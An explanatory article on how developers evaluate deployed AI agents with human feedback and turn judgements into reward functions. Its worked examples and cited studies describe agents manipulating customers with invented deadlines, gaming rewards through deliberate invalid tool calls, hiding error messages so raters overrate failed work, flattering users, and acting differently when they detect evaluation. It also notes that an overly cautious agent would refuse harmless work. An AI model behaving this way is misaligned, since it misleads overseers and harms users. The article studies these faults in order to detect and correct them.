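# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of deployed AI agents

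## What human evaluation of a deployed agent involves

Human-in-the-loop evaluation of deployed AI agents means having people judge how an agent behaves in real use, then using their judgements to correct it. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as calling tools or editing files, to complete a task. It counts as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

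Evaluators work from the trace, which is the full record of one session, including messages, actions, tool results and outcome. They need to check the outcome separately because an agent's account of what it did can be wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent whose last message says it has booked a flight. The outcome in that case is whether the reservation exists in the database.

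A reviewer is any person who judges the agent's behaviour, whether a user, a paid rater, a domain expert or an in-house tester. Feedback is explicit when the person gives it on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a score or a written comment. It is implicit when the developer infers it from what the user does, such as undoing an edit or rephrasing a request. Qualitative feedback describes in words what was good or wrong, including reasons that a score or a choice would leave out.

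### Three jobs, and how approval differs

People discover failures that nobody had thought to test for, and they judge behaviour that automated metrics do not measure, such as whether a reply was considerate. Developers use people's judgements to correct the reward function, the rule that scores the agent's behaviour. Training pushes the agent to maximise that score.

Discovering problems, judging the agent's work and supplying a reward for training place different demands on human reviewers. Discovery needs only one person to notice something once, even if nobody else would have. Judging needs consistency, and Anthropic considers a task well written if two domain experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it. Judgements used in the reward need more than consistency, because training will exploit any gap between what reviewers score highly and what the developer wanted.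 A single unusual complaint can therefore be very valuable for discovery but close to useless as a reward signal.

Many writers use "human in the loop" differently, to mean that a person approves an action before it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the phrase this way and classifies the analysis of user feedback as post-deployment monitoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the confusion to traditions that have merged. In aviation the human prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises the action, and in machine learning the human's responses become training data.

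An approver decides whether a proposed action may go ahead, knowing only what is visible at that moment. Feedback comes after the system has acted and concerns how well its behaviour met a goal. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this usual definition from research on interactive systems.

The code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit, and pressing the Tab key accepts the suggestion. That keypress both inserts the edit into the file and feeds the reward used in training. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a simplified version in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when the chance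 of acceptance is above 25%.

Acceptance figures do not distinguish a programmer who checked the edit from one who pressed Tab out of habit. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when developers count approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, especially once approval fatigue sets in.

### A refund agent, from complaint to diagnosis

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can look up an order, read the refund policy, refund up to $100 to a customer's card, issue store credit and close the ticket. The shop's accuracy metric checks whether each closed ticket ended in a refund or credit of the right amount and of a type the policy allows. The agent passes this check on 97% of tickets.

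A customer returns a $60 kettle and asks for a refund. The agent offers store credit. She asks again, and the agent repeats the offer, warning that it expires when the chat ends. She asks a third time, gets the same answer, and clicks "Accept credit". The metric counts this as a success because the policy allows credit and the amount is right.

Afterwards the customer clicks the thumbs-down and writes that the agent kept pushing credit until she gave in. Both the click and the comment are explicit feedback, and the comment is qualitative. Her repeated requests had already provided implicit feedback, but no one was monitoring for it. Her click on "Accept credit" authorised the transaction, but if the shop also counts such clicks as satisfaction, it rewards the agent for pressuring her.

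A reviewer opens the trace and sees that the policy lookup returned a rule letting the customer choose between card and credit. The agent never mentioned the choice, and it gave the customer a deadline that isn't in the policy. The reviewer writes that the agent withheld an option the policy gave the customer and invented a deadline. This description is more useful than "pushy" because a second reviewer can check another trace for the same faults.

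One trace is enough to prove that a fault exists, but it is little evidence of how common the fault is. *Insights Generator* (2026), which tests tools that summarise faults across many traces, capped the evidence-quality score at 3 for any finding, based on only one or two traces, that a fault was widespread.

To find similar cases, the team has reviewers read a random sample of 200 of the 2,000 tickets that ended in store credit last month. Searching complaints instead would miss affected customers who didn't complain. Thirty-eight of the 200 tickets show the fault, which is 19%, or between 14% and 24% after allowing for sampling error. This suggests about 380 affected customers in the month. The sample leaves out anyone who gave up and closed the chat with neither credit nor refund.

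Metrics that check only whether the agent ran correctly can overlook most of the trouble on real systems too. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, examined 107 sessions of SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their own team operates. Their full set of checks flagged 55 sessions. The checks on whether the agent had executed properly flagged 6. (The sample deliberately included extra hard sessions, so 55 in 107 is not the agent's failure rate, and language models supplied most of the judgements behind the other flags.)

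### Changing the prompt, the permissions, the tests or the reward

The easiest correction is to edit the prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives at the start of each session. If the prompt includes a line such as "offer store credit where possible", that line may be causing the fault, and an edit can go live the same day. But a model may follow an instruction in most sessions but not all.

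Permissions apply regardless of how the model handles its instructions. The shop could block the agent from issuing credit until the customer has chosen card or credit on a form the agent cannot alter. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits on what an agent may do without approval, to save human attention for decisions that need it. These limits work well for faults that depend on a single identifiable action, but would do little about a condescending tone.

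A new test turns the complaint into a case that every later version of the agent must pass, but it doesn't change the agent itself. The test simulates a customer who asks three times for a card refund. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, including those that users report, and testing both when a behavior should occur and when it shouldn't. Here that means adding a customer who does want credit, because otherwise the team may end up with an agent that never offers it.

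Changing the reward makes sense when training produced the behaviour. Suppose the shop trained its agent with 1 point for closing a ticket and another 0.3 if the customer took credit, which kept the money in the shop. Suppose every ticket closes, and customers take credit 40% of the time when they hear both options and 90% of the time under pressure. The agent then earns an average of 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.12 by being candid and 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27 by applying pressure. Further training on this reward will keep encouraging pressure, even if a new line in the prompt forbids it. A penalty for pressure must exceed the 0.15 difference, and if graders catch only half the cases, it must exceed 0.30 for each case they catch. Even then, the agent may learn a kind of pressure that the graders do not recognise.

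*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a fault of this type in Cursor's coding agent, Composer. The developers had been discarding training examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a bad score. The developers then began counting invalid calls as negative examples.

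The shop would probably edit the prompt and add the test at once, then change the reward if the fault persisted. To check for that, the team needs to choose a measure in advance. Ren and Ahn set one for every fix and also require the new version to pass checks that it hasn't caused problems elsewhere, though their own three fixes had not gone live when they wrote. For the shop, the obvious measure is the share of credit tickets that show the fault in a fresh random sample. An A/B test would give a firmer answer. The shop would randomly give each customer the old or new version and compare the results.

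### Why testing before release cannot cover live use

The shop had tested its agent. But its simulated customers accepted the first offer, so nobody ever saw the third.

Agents are hard to evaluate partly because their behavior varies so much. An agent works out its own steps, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the sequences of actions it might take, or all the ways they might fail. Rao and colleagues add that an AI system can behave differently on the same input from one run to the next, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee that it will pass the same test again. They also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in use.

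The agent's environment also changes. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists shifting data, users who adapt to the system, and uses that emerge only after release. People are the hardest part of that environment to reproduce. Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate the computer on which Composer runs commands than the person directing it.

A model can score well on benchmarks and still be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable counterparts.

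Testing before release is still necessary. A team can test every change without a failure harming customers, whereas live review finds a problem only after someone has encountered it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats deployment as a stage with its own criteria for releasing, updating and retracting an agent, which allows for both pre-release testing and live review.

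### What each kind of reviewer can see

Reviewers differ in what they have in front of them as much as in skill. Applied to the refund agent, with a rubric meaning a written list of criteria for scoring a trace:

| Reviewer | Has available | Would notice | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Her own request, the agent's messages, what happened later | That she wanted cash and came away with credit | The policy rule that gave her a choice |
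| Paid rater | The trace and a rubric | Repeated offers, if the rubric covers them | Whether such a deadline is normal in retail |
| Domain expert | The trace and knowledge of the field | That the deadline breaks policy or consumer law | Faults in the many traces there is no time to read |
| Internal tester | The agent itself and knowledge of its intended behaviour | That the agent avoids mentioning card refunds | How the pressure feels to someone who needs the money |

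Only users know what they wanted, and most never tell the developer. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained feedback, some of it as short as "wrong". Users respond to rating buttons even less often. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of a coding assistant rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Implicit feedback is more common but noisier. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi found that training on the content of this feedback improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

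A company can buy as many judgements from paid raters as it wants, but the raters may not agree with each other. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 assistant responses, with about five assessments per response. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. A language model that scored the same responses agreed more closely with the workers' average, at 0.58. Where the model and the workers differed, the researchers tended to agree with the model. They suggest the workers may have lacked domain knowledge or spent too little time on each task.

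Experts and lay raters notice different things, at least in emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. Raters judged whether each reply endorsed the user's reading of events, for instance by agreeing that a friend had behaved badly. When two clinically trained raters both saw endorsement, the majority of lay raters saw it only 60% of the time. Lay raters also found replies written in the persona of a friend and of a therapist about equally helpful, although the friend persona endorsed more than the therapist persona. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations with a response that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker read that response as validating or understanding. Both studies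 use expert judgment as the standard, so they measure disagreement with experts rather than harm to users, and neither covers agents that act through tools.

Experts are slow and expensive, as *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) observes, which pushes teams towards automated judges, language models that score traces in place of a person. In *TraceDance* (2026), a panel of these judges matched people's pass/fail decisions 81% of the time on 84 cases from real agent traces. Two people matched each other about as often, but the panel tended to give higher scores than people did. In the emotional-support study, the automated judges agreed substantially with the trained raters, and more closely than the lay raters did. Automated judges can still share the biases of the models they assess.

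Internal testers can catch a fault before any customer encounters it. GitHub trained a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, using data that seemed reasonable, taken from pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for review. Internal testers found that the model tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. They were well placed to notice this because they were programmers, the model's intended users. The refund agent's testers lack this advantage because they are not customers with a product to return.

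### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Studies of how well people evaluate deployed agents use several methods, which support different kinds of conclusions. Formal models can prove what follows from their assumptions, such as when a set of judgements is enough to determine a reward function, but not whether real reviewers meet those assumptions. Search methods can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but they don't measure how often users encounter it. In controlled experiments, researchers plant the faults or settle the right answers beforehand, so they can count what reviewers miss, though the task is somewhat artificial. Records of live systems, whether repeated ratings or logs of users' reactions, cover real work at scale but seldom distinguish cause from coincidence. Live trials can do so when users are randomly assigned to versions, but only for the outcomes the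 company chose to measure. Case reports examine one failure closely, often in the company's own account, and don't show how common such failures are. Surveys and interviews record what teams report doing, including how many of them rely on people at all.

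## Formal models of how human judgements become a reward function

Training an agent requires a score for everything it does, but people seldom give scores. They pick the better of two answers, click thumbs up or down, or write a complaint. Developers usually turn these judgements into scores with a reward model, which learns from examples of human judgement to predict the score people would give. Using a reward model this way depends on assumptions about the people judging, and several of these assumptions fail once the agent is deployed.

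### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a reward *r*, which can be any number, and let exp(*r*) be its strength. The chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B is then A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(*r*(A)) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))]. This is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. The probability of picking A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of picking A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

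The formula is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to fit the reward model. For each comparison, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total loss.

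Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 70 prefer A. If *d* is A's reward minus B's, the loss is −70 ln σ(*d*) − 30 ln(1 − σ(*d*)). Its slope is 100σ(*d*) − 70, which is zero when σ(*d*) = 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest at *d* = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, where it averages 0.61 per comparison. The average is higher both when the gap ignores the majority preference (0.69 at *d* = 0) and when it exaggerates that preference (0.95 at *d* = 3).

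If all 100 raters preferred A to B, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the rewards for A and B grew, so no finite gap would minimise it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a single best set of rewards.

In practice a neural network computes *r* from the text of the request and the answer. This lets the developer score answers that nobody has compared, but those scores are extrapolations.

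### What the comparisons leave undetermined

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If raters see everything and choose as the formula predicts, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every trace, up to one added constant. Comparisons can't reveal the constant because adding 10 to every trace's total reward leaves the differences between traces unchanged. They also don't always determine the reward of each step within a trace. Knowing the totals up to a constant is enough for training, because the best behaviour is the same whatever the constant.

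A reward function learned from comparisons is less useful for deciding whether an agent should stay in service. Reviewers normally compare two answers to the same request, so the scores for each request include an unknown constant that can differ from one request to another. If a refund agent scores 2 on one ticket and 1 on another, that doesn't show that it served the first customer better.

The gap also depends on how carefully people choose. Suppose attentive raters choose A over B 90% of the time, but half of all raters click at random. Overall, A is then chosen 70% of the time, and the fitted gap is 0.85 instead of ln 9, or about 2.2. Replacing a paid rater's choice with a hurried user's thumbs-up therefore changes the meaning of the scores, even if both groups want the same things.

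### When raters want different things

A 70–30 split could also mean that 70 people firmly prefer A and 30 just as firmly prefer B. The formula was meant for one wavering judge, but it gives the same gap of 0.85 for two opposed groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the training data. The rater's identity is one example, and the day of the week could be another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds shifts in the rater's state as a further example. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers in the pool.

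Borda count ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. For example, a chatbot that helps students apply to college might ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If most users come from richer families and prefer other content, the chatbot learns to omit it.

In an invented example, 80% of users gain 1 point each when the chatbot omits the grant, and the other 20% lose 10 points each. Users lose 1.2 points on average. But 80% of the comparisons favour omitting the grant, so the reward model scores omitting it ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than mentioning it.

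Raters can also gain by lying. Suppose three raters rank the answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. B wins 60% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 80%. A averages 70%, so B wins. If the two raters who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 60%, A's stays at 70%, and A wins, although three of the five raters still prefer B to A.

The proof assumes unlimited data and that raters compare every pair of answers equally often. A live agent mostly shows answers that its current training already favours, so the set of answers being compared is skewed, as is the group of raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains a language model on the comparisons themselves, combines conflicting preferences in the same unexamined way.

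Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a spread of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide spread indicates a possible conflict. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether the answer refused harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which instructions each rater had followed. The developer still has to decide whose preference should take priority.

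### Pairwise choices and numerical ratings

Numerical ratings can capture how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a reward to numerical utilities by least squares recovers their average, so the Pell Grant would be kept in the example above. But this requires people to report their utilities honestly and on a common scale.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) gives other reasons to prefer ratings. A comparison requires someone to watch two traces, yields one bit of information, and doesn't record whether both traces were bad. A rating on an eight-point scale carries up to three bits about a single trace, including whether it was any good.

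One method learns a reward function using only the order of a person's ratings. It takes one trace from each rating class, ranks the traces by predicted reward, and uses the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings as the loss. If a person rated three traces 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. If the ratings contain no mistakes, a reward function provably minimises this loss exactly when it orders the traces as the ratings do.

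They also had eight people rate simulated robot movements. The participants chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 classes, and often gave different ratings to movements that the simulator's reward scored about the same. The method still beat an earlier way of learning from ratings, but the researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant. A company that pools ratings from thousands of users faces a harder problem, because users may give different ratings to results they consider equally good.

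Pairwise choices remove the effect of reviewer severity, because a reviewer who consistently scores lower than others do lowers both answers' scores equally. A team could reasonably use comparisons to train the agent and ratings to decide whether it is good enough to keep running.

### Adding several signals into one reward

A developer may have a quality score from expert reviewers, a prediction of whether users will click thumbs-up, and a penalty for breaking policy. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, in which each signal's reward weight sets how much it counts. Meta and Cursor have both trained live systems on users' reactions, so the choice of weight on user approval matters in practice.

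Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.3 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With the quality weight fixed at 1 and the approval weight at *w*, the totals are:

- candid: 0.8 + 0.3*w*
- flattering: 0.6 + 0.9*w*

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.6*w* exceeds 0.2, that is, when *w* is above 1/3. At *w* = 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.89 and the flattering one 0.87. At *w* = 0.4, the candid answer scores 0.92 and the flattering one 0.96.

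The tipping point is the quality gap divided by the approval gap, so it differs from one pair of answers to the next. A team can use this to calibrate the reward function, which means adjusting its signals and weights until its rankings match considered human judgement. If experts prefer the candid answer above, *w* must be below 1/3. Suppose they like a gentler version even better, and it scores 0.75 on quality and 0.8 on approval. It loses 0.05 on quality and gains 0.5 on approval, so 0.5*w* must exceed 0.05, which puts *w* above 0.1.

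Now suppose the experts reject a subtler piece of flattery that scores 0.77 and 0.9. Rejecting it requires *w* below 0.05, which contradicts the previous result. No weight can satisfy both judgements because the approval score doesn't distinguish kindness from flattery, so the team needs another signal.

A small advantage in reward can cause a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard objective, which maximises reward while penalising distance from the starting model. At the exact optimum, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(β*r*), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation.

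If *w* = 0.5, the flattering answer scores only 0.1 higher. A model that initially gives that answer 20% of the time would give it 40% of the time at β = 10 and 97% of the time at β = 50.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Shapira and colleagues study the case where the user holds a false belief. They prove that light optimisation increases agreement if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under heavy optimisation, average reward no longer reliably predicts whether agreement will increase, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can change the result. If the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, optimisation has little agreement to amplify.

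One analysis traces the reward gap to bias in raters' choices. It proposes penalizing agreement just enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. To apply this penalty in a deployed system, a developer would need to know which of a user's beliefs are false.

### A written reward as evidence of intent

A developer who sets a reward function's weights by hand has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, rather than as the definition of it. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they were designing for.

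"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward favours speed and discourages walking on the grass. It doesn't account for lava, which the robot later encounters, because she never considered it.

The reward for a route is *w*·φ, where φ lists the route's features, such as the number of grass squares, and *w* lists their weights. Alice wrote the weights *w̃* for a training environment *M*. The probability that her true weights are *w* is then:

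P(*w* | *w̃*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ̃) / Z(*w*)

P(*w*) is how likely those weights seemed beforehand. φ̃ is the average list of features that the robot produces when it follows *w̃* in *M*, so *w*·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour would be if *w* were what Alice really wanted. β is her skill at writing rewards. Z(*w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward she might have written. Dividing by it means that a candidate *w* becomes more probable only if Alice's choice scores higher under *w* than her other options would have.

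*M* contains no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward function the designer writes. Two candidate reward functions that differ only in their lava weight therefore fit the evidence equally well, and the robot learns nothing about lava. It does learn about grass, because a designer who liked grass would probably have written a different reward function.

The robot then plans for the worst case among a sample of plausible weights. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, and the robot can take a 4-step route across one square of lava or an 8-step detour around it. If the sampled lava weights are +10, 0 and −10, the short route could score as low as −14. The detour scores −8 in every case, so the robot takes it.

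In simulated maps with 5% lava, robots using this method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the designer had built no lava detector. The method performed worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could misclassify lava as the target.

The refund agent's equivalent of the lava is a third offer of store credit, which never came up in the shop's tests. A reward that heavily penalised a third offer would have produced the same behaviour in those tests. An agent using inverse reward design would therefore have no evidence about what a third offer is worth, and would have reason to pass the ticket to a person.

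*Inverse Reward Design* assumes that the agent knows which situations its designers tested, and that their written reward worked well there. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps the second assumption, which would fail if the shop had overvalued credit from the outset. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider only rewards that are weighted sums, and designers whose errors are random rather than systematic. Their cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Deployed agents constantly meet new situations, and one that always planned for the worst would refuse a lot of harmless work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be more useful.

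### Raters who see only part of the work

The refund customer judged the agent without seeing the policy rule it had left out. Lang and colleagues work out the effects of training on judgements like hers.

In one model, a rater sees some observations of a trace, such as a log, forms a belief about what happened, and compares traces by their expected value under that belief. If the developer fits a reward in the usual way, which assumes the rater saw everything, the reward measures how good each trace looks to the rater, and training then maximises this apparent quality.

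One example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a working CUDA installation earns 10 more, and a failed one loses 5. The rater sees only the log, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages. Hiding a failure carries a further penalty *r*.

A failure with a visible error message is worth 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure is truly worth −4 − *r*, but its log is identical to that of an agent that installed the drivers and stopped, which is worth 1. If the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability *p*, the log looks worth:

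(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−4 − *r*) = 1 − *p*(5 + *r*)

Hiding the failure scores higher than showing it whenever *p*, the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure, is below 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 5, the threshold is one half. A rater who assigns a 30% probability scores the hidden failure at −2 and the visible one at −4, although the hidden one is really worth −9. Successful installations produce the same log whether or not the agent hides errors, so hiding them carries no penalty when installation succeeds, and training will favour it.

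Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as an agent looking better by increasing the rater's overestimate of its work. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive. They also define overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to stop the rater underestimating it, for example by printing a long log that nobody wants to read. They prove that if no agent both looks best and is truly best, the agent that looks best must be doing at least one of these two things.

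Making raters more suspicious doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A very suspicious rater mistakes the short, honest log for a cover-up and rates it lower. The agent then learns to attempt an installation it should have skipped.

Lang and colleagues tested whether a developer could correct for what raters can't see, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. The correction produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. It cannot work in general, because some differences don't affect what raters observe. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the raters' comparisons determine only an average value for the two. A reward function can therefore greatly overvalue the version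 with error messages switched off and still fit the data perfectly.

The theorem assumes a single rater with fixed values whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. It also assumes that each state of the world produces one fixed observation, which the agent's own claims cannot alter. None of these assumptions holds in deployment. Users differ, and agents write their own reports of what they did, which gives them another way to look successful. Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad as those in the model, and real people have since been misled in experiments. A developer can reduce the problem by having reviewers check tool results and final outcomes. Full checks cost more, so the researchers suggest mixing some of them with cheaper partial ones.

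### Optimising too hard against a reward model

A reward model still has errors even when its raters are honest and see everything. The more strongly a developer selects for high predicted scores, the more the selected answers' scores result from those errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a simple model of how predicted scores overestimate the true scores of high-scoring answers. In this model, the predicted score is the true score plus an independent error, and the true score and the error are both normally distributed with mean zero. Answers with a given predicted score then have an average true score equal to the predicted score times Var(true)/[Var(true) + Var(error)]. If the two variances are equal, answers with a predicted score of 2 have an average true score of 1, and answers with a predicted score of 4 have an average true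 score of 2, so the overestimate doubles from 1 to 2.

True quality still rises in that simple case, but "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports experiments in which it rose and then fell. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They generated 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model and trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

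One way to optimise is best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The gold score followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), where α reflects the early gains and β the damage from over-optimisation. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's outputs have shifted from the starting model's. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. The curve fitted on values of *n* up to 1,000 also predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, *d*(α − β ln *d*).

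*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model.

More human judgements help, but slowly. In Gao and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. Allowing a divergence greater than about log *M* therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

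They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range √(ln *M*) rises from about 2.5 to 3.6, so 500 times as much feedback increases this factor by only about 40%. The formula fitted well even when random noise flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, though, plain log *M* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

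Both studies use a fixed gold model, which allowed the researchers to see where true quality peaked. A team running a deployed agent can't see that peak because it has only more human judgement to check against, and users' needs and standards drift. The obvious response is to collect fresh judgements on the agent's latest behaviour and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

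### Choosing which live outputs to ask about

If judgements are scarce, a developer should ask for the ones most informative for training the reward model. Li and colleagues do this before release by asking people to compare the pair of answers whose reward gap is most uncertain given the comparisons so far. In one test, a reward model trained on 6,400 comparisons selected this way predicted people's choices 70.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for one trained on the same number chosen at random.

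After release, the most informative pair of answers to compare may include one that serves the user badly. Li and colleagues measure this harm as regret, which for each question is the reward of the best available answer minus the average reward of the two answers shown. A bad answer therefore adds to regret even when the other answer is the best available.

Their method first discards any answer that is clearly worse than another, even after allowing for uncertainty. It then shows the most uncertain pair among those that remain. Suppose three possible replies have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2:

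| Pair | Estimated gap | Uncertainty | Estimated regret if shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Before release, the method would select B and C for comparison because they are the most uncertain pair. In live use, it drops C because C trails A by 0.8 and the uncertainty is only 0.6. B might still be better than A, so the method selects A and B.

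Li and colleagues prove that total regret grows no faster than about the square root of the number of questions. The upper bound on average regret per question therefore roughly halves each time the number of questions quadruples. Their experiment simulated deployment by feeding an existing dataset to the system in 20 chunks. In this simulation, their method earned higher rewards than showing random pairs of answers, the two best answers, or the best and the worst.

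The proof assumes that someone answers every question and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Real users rarely respond, and those who do may not be typical. Comparing an agent's actions is also difficult because many of them happen only once. The shop can't refund a customer's card, issue store credit for the same kettle, and then ask which she preferred. It would have to show her two proposed resolutions before acting, and her choice would be weak evidence of how either would turn out.

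The reward must also be a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, and the method measures uncertainty only in terms of those features. If none of them reflects pressure on the customer, a pushy reply and a polite one can get the same reward even if the customer finds them very different, and the method would generate no question about the difference.

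## Methods for finding failures nobody anticipated

Adjusting a reward fixes only the faults people have already found, and looking for strange events is often a poor way to find new ones.

An anomaly is an event unlike most others, such as a customer writing to the refund agent in Latin. It is harmless if the agent replies properly. A corner case lies at the edge of the agent's rules, often where two limits meet, such as a refund of exactly $100 on the last day of the returns period. Developers can list corner cases in advance and write a test for each. The method in *AdaT²* (2026) writes these tests automatically for airline, retail, telecom and banking agents. Its evaluation measures how many explicit boundaries the tests cover, and which sides of those boundaries they test.

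An unknown unknown is a failure that the system does not flag as doubtful and that its developers did not think to test for. The refund agent's invented deadline is an example. Because it was common, an alarm for unusual traces would have missed it, though it would have caught the Latin.

### What random review costs

The simplest method is to read traces at random. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of traces, the chance that *n* random traces contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one example, this must equal 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

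| Failure rate | Traces to read | Hours at five minutes each | Hours if the reviewer overlooks half the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 | 50 |
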